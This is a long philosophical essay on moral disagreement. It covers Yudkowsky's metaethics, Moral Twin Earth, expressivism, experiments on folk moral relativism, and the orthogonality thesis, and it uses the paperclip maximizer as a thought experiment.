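The confusion about consciousness matters most here because it means Bob can misstate his own final goals. So two people who announce different final goals may still have the same standard.

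Yudkowsky then imagines how Bob and Sally might talk if they were unrealistically sophisticated. Each thinks that most humans would come to agree with them after hearing the same facts and arguments, so they treat the question as a shared one and conclude that at least one of them is wrong. But they also notice that neither can fully inspect their own standard, so their standards might differ on this point. In that case, Bob says, "We would agree that we have a disagreement, but we would both be wrong," because they would mean different things by "right".

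On this account, Bob and Sally cannot tell whether they really disagree just by noticing that they are quarrelling. They have to keep arguing, and even then they may never be sure.

Yudkowsky denies that a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer disagree about what they *should* make, though they can disagree about how much iron an asteroid contains. Each would need some standard for using the word "should". Without paperclips, pencils or any other particular standard, he thinks there is no question left for them to disagree about.

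Yudkowsky makes the same point more playfully in *Hot Air Doesn't Disagree* (2008). People and rocks fall when pushed off a cliff, while hot air rises, but this difference is not a moral disagreement. Nor do a fox and a rabbit morally disagree about whether the fox should eat the rabbit. He thinks different behavior should make us suspect a moral disagreement only in the few systems that represent moral arguments which could change our minds about what to do. A paperclip maximizer could recite any moral argument we liked, but it does not choose its actions by considering what is right.

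### The psychopath's pill

Yudkowsky warns against treating other people like paperclip maximizers. He considers it extreme to tell a fellow human, "We have nothing to argue about, we are only different optimization processes." An optimization process, in his sense, is anything that steers the world towards some outcomes rather than others. He also points out that if we assume our opponents mean something else by "right", the discussion is over. He thinks we owe people the courtesy of hearing their arguments and assuming, at first, that we really disagree.

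Yudkowsky extends this even to some psychopaths. Suppose a psychopath would, if fully informed, choose to take a pill that made him care about other people. Yudkowsky thinks this man shares our moral standard. By his own standard, something is wrong with his lack of concern, so we have something to discuss with him. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if someone told him that his ability to care was damaged. He admits that some psychopaths might refuse it no matter what they learned.

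The test must consider why someone accepts the pill. A prisoner might take it only to impress a parole board, and a paperclip maximizer might accept becoming a little kinder in return for enough paperclips. Neither choice would show that the agent shares our standard.

One reader objected that Yudkowsky wants to care about others only because he already does. Yudkowsky answered that he was imagining his concern as damaged, not missing, and that he would want the pill because he values humanity and wants to stay with it. Another reader then asked whether he would take a pill to care *less* if he learned he cared more than most people do. Most kind people would surely refuse, because they care about others' welfare, not about being typical. If so, the test will pick out only psychopaths who already have some concern for others, or some other value, that gives them a reason to change.

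How far people share a standard depends partly on evolution. A complex organ like the eye depends on many genes working together. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so the organ can evolve only if almost everyone has most of the genes it needs. Yudkowsky expects the brain's machinery for moral judgement to be nearly universal for the same reason. But small differences can matter too. Two people with the same machinery for empathy may still differ greatly in how much empathy they feel.

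Experience could also make people differ. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined a "something maximizer", a machine that makes as many copies as it can of the first object it receives. Two identical machines, one given a paperclip and the other a pencil, would want different things forever. If upbringing fills in parts of our values this way, the word "right" might not refer to the same standard for two people from different cultures. Yudkowsky replied to his critics that he had not claimed all humans would end up with the same standard, only that people tend to underestimate how similar we are. That reply is reasonable, but it means he cannot rule out that some human moral quarrels are like the one between the paperclip and pencil maximizers.

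### When neither side can be persuaded

Chappell was not satisfied with Yudkowsky's answer. He agreed that people can be wrong about their own moral commitments, but he had imagined a case where Bob's standard really does prohibit abortion and Sally's really does allow it. He thought they could still disagree, even if no argument could move either of them. He did not claim that this refuted Yudkowsky's theory, but he called denying their disagreement "a hefty bullet to bite".

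Yudkowsky had already discussed this possibility in the post, saying that two such people would be wrong to think they disagreed. He added that Chappell could treat moral disagreement as an appearance that needs explaining, but not as an unquestionable premise. Chappell can accept this and still consider a theory less plausible if it explains the appearance away.

One reason Bob might be impossible to persuade is that he reasons badly. Suppose his own principles imply that abortion is permissible, but only brain surgery would get him to see it. Chappell would call Bob mistaken, and he asked whether Yudkowsky could too. That depends on how Yudkowsky defines Bob's standard. If it is whatever Bob would say after hearing all the facts and arguments, Bob is not mistaken, because hearing them wouldn't change his answer. If it is what Bob would conclude if he also reasoned well, he is mistaken,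 and Yudkowsky can agree with Chappell.

But Bob may reason well from principles that Sally does not share. To say that one of them is still mistaken, Chappell needs a standard that applies to both. He suggested that morality consists of standards common to all fully reasonable agents. A reader replied that this only moves the problem to the word "reasonable", since a brilliant pencil maximizer would be unreasonable only in Chappell's sense. Chappell did not try to define the word. He thinks some facts about what is reasonable are basic, and that every theory has to take something as basic.

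He defended this by describing an agent that reasons backwards from experience. The more often the sun has risen, the less this agent expects it to rise tomorrow. Pointing out that its method has always failed will not change its mind, because it takes past failure as a sign that the method is about to work. Its beliefs may be consistent, but they are plainly unreasonable, so being reasonable must involve more than consistency. Chappell thinks it may also involve having certain moral concerns. This resembles Parfit's comparison between reasons for believing and reasons for caring, and a follower of Hume can again answer that basic goals, unlike beliefs, cannot be false.

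### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a case in which two groups seem to disagree without sharing a standard. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers, which people there call "water", has a different chemical make-up. If a visitor from Earth says, "That isn't water," and a local says, "Yes, it is," most philosophers think they are not really disagreeing. Once a chemist explains the difference, they can drop the argument.

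Horgan and Timmons changed the moral words instead. Suppose that people's use of "right" on Earth turns out to depend on which acts have the best overall results. People on Moral Twin Earth also use "right" to decide what to do, and to praise and criticise one another, but their use depends on certain duties, regardless of the results. Now suppose that a mob will kill ten people unless a sheriff frames an innocent man. An Earthling says it is right to frame him, and a Twin Earthling says it is wrong. Unlike the water drinkers, they don't drop the argument when they find out how their words differ. They still seem to disagree about what the sheriff should do.

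Horgan and Timmons were attacking a form of moral realism on which "right" refers to whatever property regulates our use of the word. Their case is also a problem for Yudkowsky, whose theory implies that the Twin Earthling is not talking about rightness. Yudkowsky has said that murder would not become good on such a planet, however its inhabitants used their words. That follows from his theory, but it does not explain why we seem to disagree with the inhabitants.

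Yudkowsky could reply that we only seem to disagree with them because they are so much like us. We may be assuming, as Bob and Sally do, that further argument would change one side's mind. It is less clear that we disagree with a machine that has a word for whichever option produces the most paperclips and always chooses that option. The machine uses the word to decide what to do, but not to blame anyone or to feel guilty. So the sense of disagreement may depend on how closely the role of a word in another agent's life matches the role of "right" in ours. If so, there will be borderline cases, and the judgements of a few philosophers may be a poor guide to them. This is one reason researchers have run experiments to find out what other people think.

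### A clash of attitudes or plans

Expressivists can explain the disagreement on Moral Twin Earth without finding a fact that the two sides dispute. Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher who developed an early form of expressivism in the 1930s and 1940s, distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. If I want us to go to the cinema and you want us to go to a concert, we may agree about what each offers and still disagree about where to go. Stevenson thought moral disagreements typically involve a clash of attitudes like this, often along with a clash of beliefs. The Earthling favors framing the innocent man and the Twin Earthling opposes it, so they disagree in attitude even though they use different standards.

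Agents can want incompatible things without disagreeing morally, though. Each of the two mothers whose children need the same liver may think the other is right to want it for her own child. They may even agree that the hospital should draw lots.

Allan Gibbard's version handles the case of the mothers better. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he treats a judgement about what someone ought to do as a plan for what to do in that person's position. Caligula plans to burn the village. A villager can plan for his position too, with his power and even his tastes, and her plan is not to burn it. Nobody could consistently adopt both plans, and Gibbard thinks their disagreement consists in this inconsistency. The mothers can share one plan, which is to accept the result of the draw whichever mother one is.

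By this test, the farmers and the paperclip agent disagree. The agent plans to dig up the wheat, and the farmers' plan for an agent in its position is to leave the wheat alone. The paperclip and pencil maximizers disagree too, if each has a plan for the other's position. The paperclip maximizer would prefer the pencil maximizer to make paperclips, and the pencil maximizer would prefer the paperclip maximizer to make pencils.

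Part of the difference between Gibbard and Yudkowsky is verbal. Both can say that the two maximizers have incompatible goals and that learning more facts might never reconcile those goals. But on Gibbard's theory, the farmers can call the agent's plan mistaken, because calling a plan mistaken is a way of rejecting it. On Yudkowsky's, the agent may be doing wrong without being mistaken about anything.

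Gibbard's account fits Moral Twin Earth better, since it does not need a shared standard, but Yudkowsky's account explains ordinary moral error more simply. Biko was wrong about 91 because he applied his own standard badly, and Bob may be wrong about abortion for the same reason. An expressivist can say Bob would change his plans if he thought more carefully, but must then explain why the new plans would be better and not just different.

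### Carlsmith's three positions

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who often writes about Yudkowsky's ideas, asks whether what we should do could be completely alien to us. He means "should" to cover all our reasons, not just moral ones. Suppose the highest good turned out to be making as much helium as possible. Could we understand everything there is to know about helium and about what we should do, and still see nothing appealing in making it? Carlsmith compares three positions on this question.

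| Position | Does what you should do depend on your current values? | Would ideal understanding bring your values into line with it? | What should a paperclip maximizer do? | What would it want on ideal reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | No | No | Promote flourishing, or whatever the true standard requires | To make paperclips |
| Internalist realism | No | Yes | Promote flourishing, or whatever the true standard requires | To promote flourishing, or whatever the true standard requires |
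| Internalist anti-realism | Yes | Yes | Make paperclips | To make paperclips |

Externalist realism lets the farmers say that the agent should spare the wheat, even if it will never want to. The drawback is that the farmers could be in the agent's position. If the true standard required helium, visiting aliens might be horrified that the farmers waste their lives on wheat and children, and the farmers might understand the aliens perfectly and still not care.

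Carlsmith finds internalist realism the most intuitive position, and he suspects many people hope for it. If it is true, the agent would give up paperclips once it fully understood what matters. But, like Williams, he finds it hard to see how understanding could give an agent new concerns no matter what it cared about before.

Street's view is a form of internalist anti-realism, on which nobody has to worry about a duty to make helium that is unconnected to their own values. But it also implies that a perfectly coherent paperclip maximizer should make paperclips, even if it has to kill a man called Bob to do it. Carlsmith considers softening this by letting the truth of such claims depend on the speaker, so that "the maximizer should not kill Bob" is true when we say it, while "I should kill Bob" is true when the maximizer says it. He thinks this still leaves something out, because we can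 fight the maximizer or trade with it, but we cannot show that it cares about the wrong things by any standard beyond our own.

Yudkowsky's view does not fit any single position in the table. He agrees with the externalist realist that the paperclip maximizer should, in our sense of "should", spare the wheat, and that it would still want paperclips after any amount of reflection. About humans, he is closer to the anti-realist. He thinks "right" names a standard that humans roughly share, so helium could not be the highest good if no human could ever see value in it. The farmers can therefore condemn the agent without risking that they themselves have a duty to promote something no human could value. But the agent could invent a word for its own standard and use it to condemn the farmers in the same way.

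Richard Ngo thought that Carlsmith had made anti-realism look weaker than it is. When Ngo says that someone should do something, he means roughly that the moral theory he endorses would tell them to do it, and he is also expressing support for that theory. By a moral theory, he means a set of preferences, largely about how to treat others, that applies to everyone. He therefore doesn't have to say that the paperclip maximizer should make paperclips. He doesn't even have to grant that this is true from the maximizer's perspective, because the maximizer only wants paperclips and endorses no moral theory.

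Carlsmith did not think this mattered much, because we can imagine a maximizer that moralizes. It might believe that everyone ought to make paperclips, apply this rule to itself as strictly as to anyone else, and scold the farmers for wasting good land on wheat. Ngo replied that we might be able to reason with such a maximizer, for instance by asking whether it would want to be in pain itself. He was cautiously hopeful that any rational agent committed to a universal rule would end up with a reasonable morality.

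A consistent agent can resist this kind of argument. Caligula admits that a rival sadist has every reason to torture him, and a moralising maximizer would let someone melt it down if that produced even one more paperclip. The moralising maximizer also makes it harder to believe Yudkowsky's claim that we and a paperclip maximizer do not disagree. If it calls the farmers wicked as it digs up their wheat, and they call it wicked in return, they would surely say that they disagree with it, though they are no more likely to change its mind than if it had said nothing.

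## How do people in fact judge agents whose values differ from theirs?

Philosophers who argue about whether we disagree with a paperclip maximizer often appeal to what most people would say. In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues asked people about very similar agents called Pentars, extraterrestrials who have no interest in friendship or love and whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

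Earlier experiments had suggested that ordinary people are moral objectivists, who think that when two people hold opposite moral views, at least one of them must be mistaken. In one, Shaun Nichols described two men who disagreed about whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and about 78% of participants said that one man was right and the other wrong. But his story didn't suggest that the two men came from different societies. Sarkissian and colleagues compare this to a disagreement about whether January is a winter month. If both speakers seem to live in the United States, we will say that one of them must be wrong, but we would answer differently if one lived in Australia.

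### The Pentar experiments

In the first study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. A classmate thinks each act is wrong, but a second judge thinks it is permissible. The second judge was Sam, an ordinary student at their own college, for some students, a Mamilon, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, for others, and a Pentar for the rest. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong.

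Average agreement was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. The Pentar average was below the midpoint of 4, so the students leaned towards saying that the Pentar and the classmate could both be correct. Their answers varied a lot, with a standard deviation of more than 2 points in every group.

The researchers repeated the study with 151 students in Singapore, because American students might simply think it rude to judge other cultures. The pattern was the same but weaker, with the judge's identity accounting for about 4% of the variation in answers, against 16% in New York. Answers also differed among 61 students in Charleston who saw all three cases side by side, with averages of 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7. Seeing the cases together could have led them to notice the inconsistency and change their answers, as people often do when they notice their own bias.

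Another 118 Charleston students read either that the killer and the stabber were American or that they were Algerian. The agents' nationality made no overall difference, but the identity of the judge still mattered a great deal. In Harman's terms, the students' answers looked more like relativism about judgements than relativism about agents.

The students were less relativist about facts than about morality. At Duke University, 88 students considered disagreements between a classmate and a Mamilon. Their average agreement that someone must be wrong was 3.3 for moral cases, such as whether it was wrong to rob the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday, and 5.5 for factual cases, such as whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew there in a helicopter.

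Some students might have taken "wrong" to mean only "unreasonable", so in the last study the researchers asked 90 more Duke students one of two clearer questions. Some rated whether at least one of the two beliefs must be *incorrect*, and the others rated whether at least one person must lack *good reason* for his belief. In moral cases, the average rating was 2.9 for "incorrect" and 4.4 for "no good reason". In factual cases, the averages were 4.7 and 3.0. So the students were more willing to grant that a Mamilon's moral belief was correct than that he had good reason to hold it. Sarkissian and colleagues conclude that people distinguish truth from justification. But the moral ratings are strange, because a thoughtful relativist would expect the Mamilon to have good reasons for a belief that is true by his own culture's standards. The students may therefore not have had a settled theory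 in mind.

These studies ask about the Pentar's opinion of a human killer, not about a Pentar that kills. A student could accept that the Pentar's opinion is correct by its own standards and still say that the Pentar would do wrong if it turned her neighbours into pentagons. She may also deny that anyone has to be mistaken without being a relativist, because she may think, as Yudkowsky does, that an alien with a different standard is not talking about what is right at all.

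### What did people think the alien understood?

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that many participants doubted whether the alien had understood what happened. A participant who reads only that a man stabbed a passer-by may suppose that the alien thinks it was a ritual the victim had agreed to. The alien would then be right about the act he has in mind, and the classmate right about a different act. So a participant can say that both are correct and still believe that stabbing an unwilling stranger is wrong by anyone's standards.

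To check this, Sousa and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 615 American adults. They also asked participants to what extent they had assumed that the more permissive judge understood the victim's wish not to be hurt.

| Judge who calls the act permissible | "At least one must be wrong": Sarkissian and colleagues, New York | The same question: Sousa and colleagues | Assumed that this judge understood the victim's wishes |
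|---|---|---|---|
| Another American student | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Member of an isolated tribe | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Pentar | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

All figures are averages on a scale from 1 to 7. The more alien the judge, the less participants assumed it understood about the victim's wishes and American moral views, and those who assumed less understanding were also less likely to say that someone had to be wrong. But when Sousa and colleagues controlled for these assumptions, the gap between the American student and the Pentar shrank only from 1.5 points to 1.1, so they explain only part of the shift. Participants may have made other assumptions that the researchers did not include.

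Their next study left participants less to assume by specifying that the stabbing victim was innocent and unwilling and that the murdered child was healthy. The 244 participants had to say whether only the judge who condemned the act was correct, both judges were correct, or there was no truth of the matter. The share who said that only the condemning judge was correct was 82% when the other judge was American, 74% when he belonged to the tribe, and 53% when he was an alien, Velvet. Velvet could not feel friendship, love, pleasure or pain, and some participants wrote that such a creature could not tell right from wrong.

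A third study, with 238 participants, varied what Velvet felt and understood. When Velvet had human feelings and understood that people find being stabbed painful and undesirable, 74% said that only the condemning judge was correct. When it understood this but had no such feelings, 70% still said so. The figure fell to 48% when Velvet had neither the feelings nor the understanding.

The 70% result comes closest to showing how people would judge a paperclip maximizer, which knows all about suffering but is unmoved by it. However, Sousa and colleagues left out the pentagons in these two studies, so participants were not judging an alien with a consuming goal of its own. Velvet's feelings may also have mattered. Among participants who read that it understood pain, 23% said both judges were correct if it had no feelings, compared with 6% if it felt as humans do. The total for the condemning judge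 hardly changed because fewer people said there was no truth of the matter when Velvet had no feelings.

Sousa and colleagues also asked whether people condemn practices that another culture accepts. In two studies, 88% and 92% of participants agreed with an outsider who said that a tribesman was wrong to kill his healthy child for being unattractive, even though his tribe allowed it. Only 58% and 37% agreed when the child had a deadly, contagious disease. People seem to treat injustice, but not harm in itself, as wrong in every culture.

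For acts as cruel as these, the combined results favour Sousa and colleagues. Most people think an alien who approves of a pointless stabbing is mistaken, provided it knows what the stabbing does to the victim. But more than a quarter of participants did not say so even then, and misunderstanding did not fully explain the gap found when the original experiment was repeated.

### How stable are these answers?

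Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2025), find this criticism of the Pentar experiments convincing, but they doubt that people have one fixed view about moral truth. The same person often treats some moral questions as objective and others as relative. Earlier researchers also found that people give more objectivist answers after learning that most others agree about an issue, and fewer after a cooperative conversation than after a competitive one. Neither the level of agreement nor the type of conversation seems relevant to whether moral truth is objective.

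Moss and colleagues suggest that people use these answers to show how much disagreement they will tolerate. They asked participants to evaluate a man who said either that both sides of a moral dispute can be correct by their own standards, or that at most one can be. Participants thought the relativist was more tolerant and empathic and a better person to have around, but that the objectivist took morality more seriously. When the researchers asked people to answer so as to impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, people changed their answers to suit that person. But they didn't do so when they were only told that such a person would evaluate them, so it is unclear how often people adjust their answers to impress others.

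If Moss and colleagues are right, people who say a Mamilon's view could also be correct may partly be expressing tolerance towards a distant culture. They add that participants may misunderstand questions about whether both sides can be correct. Smith and other philosophers assumed that ordinary people are objectivists and tried to make sense of this objectivism. The experiments support their assumption for pointless stabbings, but not for morality in general.

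### Would the disagreement survive agreement on the facts?

People who think that a Mamilon has misunderstood a stabbing expect him to condemn it once someone explains it to him. Philosophers call a moral disagreement *fundamental* if it would remain even if both sides agreed on all the relevant nonmoral facts, as a pure value difference would.

The American philosopher Richard Brandt tried to apply this test to the Hopi of Arizona, among whom he did fieldwork in the 1940s. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied strings to them and played with them so roughly that they soon died, and the adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that might explain this, for example that birds feel no pain or that an afterlife makes up for their suffering. He found none, and concluded that the Hopi had a different basic attitude to animal suffering. Michele Moody-Adams replied that it is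 very hard for an outsider to learn enough about a practice to rule out every such explanation.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias thought a better-documented case passes the test. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had found that white Southerners in the United States were more likely than white Northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult. In one experiment, employers received a letter from an invented job applicant who admitted to killing a man in a fight. The man had boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to come outside. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than Northern ones, but not when the applicant's crime was car theft.

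Doris and Plakias argued that disagreement about the facts did not seem to explain the regional difference, since people in both regions know what an insult is. A sceptic could still suggest that Southerners expect a man who lets an insult pass to suffer worse later. If so, they may approve of fighting back partly as a means to safety. We could test this by asking whether they would still approve if nobody else would ever hear about the insult. As with the Hopi, the disagreement looks fundamental only because nobody has found a factual belief that explains it, so the conclusion depends on how thoroughly people have searched for one.

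### Love for us, hatred for them

In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) report five studies with 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Participants tended to attribute their own side's aggression more to love for their group than to hatred of the other side, and the other side's aggression more to hatred than to love.

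The first study asked 285 Americans to rate the motives of their own party and the opposing one on seven-point scales. According to The Week's *Love and hate in Israel and Palestine*, love meant empathy, compassion and kindness, while hate included dislike and indifference. Democrats and Republicans showed the same asymmetry, and it remained when Waytz and colleagues accounted for political ideology. Young's explanation, which Boston College reported, is that we often see members of our own group being kind to one another but see our rivals only during conflict.

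Someone who fights out of love for his people may hurt the enemy only to protect them, while someone who fights out of hatred may want to hurt the enemy as an end in itself. So people who overestimate their enemies' hatred will see a clash of final goals where there is only a clash over means. If each side describes its own motives correctly, both are wrong about the other's. But people also flatter themselves, so the studies do not show which description is false. People can also be indifferent to their enemies without wanting to hurt them.

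Waytz and colleagues report that people with this bias are less willing to negotiate or to vote for a compromise. They also found that offering people money to judge the other side accurately reduced the bias, so at least some participants could give their opponents more credit than they first had.

### Are our enemies evil?

Yudkowsky's *Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?* (2007) gives a reason to distrust the impression that an enemy simply hates us. We tend to explain people's actions by their character and overlook their situation, which psychologists call *correspondence bias*. Yudkowsky thinks this bias gets much stronger when someone offends us. But exceptionally evil dispositions are rare, so we should first ask what an enemy might believe that would lead someone of average character to do the same thing.

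Yudkowsky's example was the hijackers of 11 September 2001. He thought they believed they were doing right, had not been born hating freedom, and might have become police officers with a different upbringing. He did not conclude that they were justified or that their victims should not have fought back. He thinks we sometimes have to kill a person who is "the hero of their own story", and that this is a tragedy even when it is the best choice.

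A person can think himself a hero and still have terrible final goals. Gibbard's Caligula might be proud to be the scourge of mankind. To learn whether the hijackers' final goals conflicted with ours, we would have to know whether they would still have carried out the attack if they had stopped believing that God wanted them to. Yudkowsky's argument also relies on what most people are like, so it gives no reason to expect that a hostile Pentar secretly has ordinary goals.

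A later reply on LessWrong argued that many people really are evil, meaning that they knowingly harm others for no tangible gain and expect no good to come of it. The writer cited an experimental game in which players often reduced their own winnings to reduce their opponent's by more, and a poll in which 28% of people admitted to malicious online activity against a stranger. After allowing for joke answers and for people carried away by an argument, the writer guessed that about 15% of people were evil or had been at some time.

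Other users pointed out that players might behave spitefully for fun when the stakes are tiny, and that someone who reports a stranger's offensive posts may call the reporting malicious while thinking it does good. Another said that people who drag others down want something else, such as looking better by comparison. The objection was that by this reasoning almost nothing would be a final goal, since we could also say that a bank robber wants money only because it makes him feel good.

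That objection is fair, but we can still ask what would satisfy a particular bully. If he wants status, he should be just as happy to win it in a race. If he keeps hurting his victim when he has nothing to gain and nobody is watching, it becomes more likely that he wants the victim to suffer for its own sake. The poll's questions did not cover this, so we cannot use it to estimate how many people have such a goal.

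Yudkowsky and the reply also largely discussed different people. Yudkowsky was writing about enemies in war and politics, and he made an exception for true psychopaths. In *Human Evil and Muddled Thinking*, he accepted that human evil exists, including cruelty and torture. The reply was mainly about bullies and internet trolls, who often pick on people who have never opposed them. *The Three Kinds of Evil*, another forum post, separates people who harm others for enjoyment from those who do it as a means to something else and those who think it righteous. It describes serious harm for enjoyment as relatively rare.

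For political enemies, the evidence mostly supports Yudkowsky. Studies by Waytz and colleagues show that people on each side of a conflict attribute more hatred to the other side than that side reports feeling, so our strong impression that an enemy hates us is poor evidence that he does. The reply is more convincing about the harm of assuming that everyone means well. Its writer was severely bullied as a child, and the adults in charge encouraged the children to talk and make peace, which only brought the bullies and their victim together more often.

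## Does an agent's intelligence affect the judgement?

The people who read about Velvet judged it partly by what they thought it understood. Intelligence might affect our judgement in two ways. It might make an agent's goals more likely to be right. If so, the farmers should wonder whether a brilliant agent that wants paperclips has seen something they missed. Intelligence might also make bad conduct worse, as when we think less of a swindler who planned for years than of a thief who grabbed a wallet. Someone could accept the second idea and reject the first.

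Most people seem to expect a more intelligent agent to be more moral. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one, 362 British adults read about a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI whose intelligence rose from very low to superhuman. The study told them that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Participants still expected the change to make Tom and OmegaAI care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. On a seven-point scale, ratings of this moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and by twice as much for OmegaAI. Ratings of moral understanding rose by about 2.5 points for both.

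It is reasonable to expect a cleverer agent to understand morality better. The dispute is over whether it would also care more.

### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the view that an agent's intelligence need not affect how one judges it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so an agent of any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

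The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. It does not imply that all combinations of intelligence and final goals are equally likely or equally easy to build, or that all goals are equally good. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis more cautiously, as the claim that great skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal.

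The main argument for the thesis is that the same planning ability can serve any goal. A simple planner lists the available actions, predicts their outcomes, scores the outcomes and picks the action with the best score. Suppose it is considering three uses for the farmers' fields:

| Plan | Predicted paperclips | Predicted people fed |
|---|---|---|
| Build the wire mill | 5 million | 0 |
| Build a small mill and keep half the wheat | 2 million | 200 |
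| Keep all the wheat | 0 | 400 |

The planner builds the large mill if it scores outcomes by paperclips, and keeps the wheat if it scores them by people fed. Better predictions would help it with either goal, but would not determine which goal it uses to score outcomes.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is will get little done. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, and claims that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal.

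Armstrong thinks that people who deny that a highly capable agent could have a final goal like maximizing paperclips must accept some very strong claims. Suppose a powerful being truthfully threatens to destroy a society unless the society designs such an agent. Someone who thinks the agent is impossible has to say that the society would fail even with a million years and huge resources.

That does seem hard to believe, but an agent only has to reach similar outcomes from very different starting points for Armstrong to count it as having a goal. A philosopher who thinks that wanting something for its own sake involves seeing it as good could reply that the society has built a machine that makes paperclips without wanting them, but the farmers would starve whether or not the machine wanted paperclips.

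A moral realist can accept the thesis. Even if starving people is wrong whatever anyone thinks, an agent could know this and not care, as Carlsmith's externalist realist expects. Bostrom adds that the thesis could hold even if everyone who fully grasped moral truths were moved to act on them, because a superb planner might lack some other ability needed to grasp them. Similarly, he says the man with Future Tuesday Indifference may be irrational, as Parfit thought, and still be excellent at planning. Equating intelligence with skill at planning makes the thesis easier to defend, but it leaves open whether an agent good at every kind of thinking would still want paperclips.

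### Would a better thinker discover what is right?

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that since humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, an agent with greater general intelligence could too, and that it should then see that making only paperclips is not worthwhile.

Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that being able to reconsider a goal is different from having a motive to change it. In a short summary of his paper, he gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If the footballer started wanting the other team to win, he might join them, so the change would be bad by the standard of his present goal. In the same way, the paperclip agent might write excellent ethics papers and still see that becoming ethical would leave it with fewer paperclips. An agent can sometimes have a motive to change its final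 goals, though. For example, Bostrom notes that if others could inspect an agent's goals, the agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that they would trade with it.

People do change their final goals, which seems to count against Dung's view. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. This is unconvincing, since people also want their children to flourish for its own sake, and some starve themselves for a cause. His better reply is that humans and machines may differ in this respect, and that the thesis requires only that some possible agents keep their goals.

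A forum post, *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, compares morality with mathematics. An agent capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus and know that nobody can be a married bachelor, though it could not learn these things just by observing the world. The post argues that if there are similar moral truths, the agent should discover them too, and that a fully rational agent would act on them.

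One difference is that mathematical mistakes get in the agent's way. If it miscalculates the load on a beam, its mill falls down, but a false belief about the value of human life doesn't reduce the number of paperclips it makes. It might still find moral truths, since people have proved many theorems they had no use for. Chappell, himself a moral realist, gave a more general reason for doubt in his reply to the post. He argued that there are many coherent sets of beliefs and that reasoning leads a thinker towards a nearby one, so a thinker who starts in the wrong place may never reach the true one. The post's writer answered that reasoning can also reveal new truths. They were disagreeing about how anyone learns moral truths. The early Smith, who hoped that careful reasoners would converge, had the same disagreement with his critics.

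Even if the agent learned the moral truth, it would still have to care. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has set out an argument, which Dung discusses, that would close this gap:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. We can know them, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

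Philosophers call the third premise moral internalism. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The argument therefore relies on respectable views, though Dung notes that realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

Dung thinks the argument misunderstands internalism, which is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a professor could exist, but say that he is not really judging that he ought to act that way, perhaps because he uses moral words only to report what other people call right or wrong. They could say the same of a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone. If they are right, the machine lacks a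 kind of moral knowledge and the second premise is false, but the machine could still plan just as well.

### Must an agent that understands suffering want to prevent it?

David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering, argued with Yudkowsky on LessWrong about whether some knowledge motivates everyone who has it. Pearce said that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it". He thought an agent with no feelings might be good at calculating, but he could not see how its goal would survive the discovery of what agony is like. He thought psychopaths lack understanding too. In his view, everyone feels like the centre of the universe, and most people sometimes see through this illusion, but psychopaths do not.

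Yudkowsky replied that the agent could know everything about agony that helps to predict what people will do. It could predict that Pearce would call agony intrinsically motivating, and explain why he believed this. If Pearce defined "knowing" agony as being moved by it, a creature with overwhelming feelings about paperclips could say that Pearce didn't know how wonderful paperclips were, since otherwise he would be making them.

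Another participant asked whether predicting that people in pain will scream is enough to know that pain *hurts*. It probably isn't, since someone who had never felt pain would learn something from her first toothache. But Pearce needs to show that anyone who knows how pain feels wants it to stop in others too. Caligula is a counterexample, since he has had toothache and tortures people because he knows how much pain hurts.

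Pearce said, in a remark about drugs, that changes to different brain systems can produce bliss without desire, or desire without pleasure. This also counts against him, because if feeling and wanting can occur separately in one person, it is harder to believe that understanding another person's feelings must make one want to change them.

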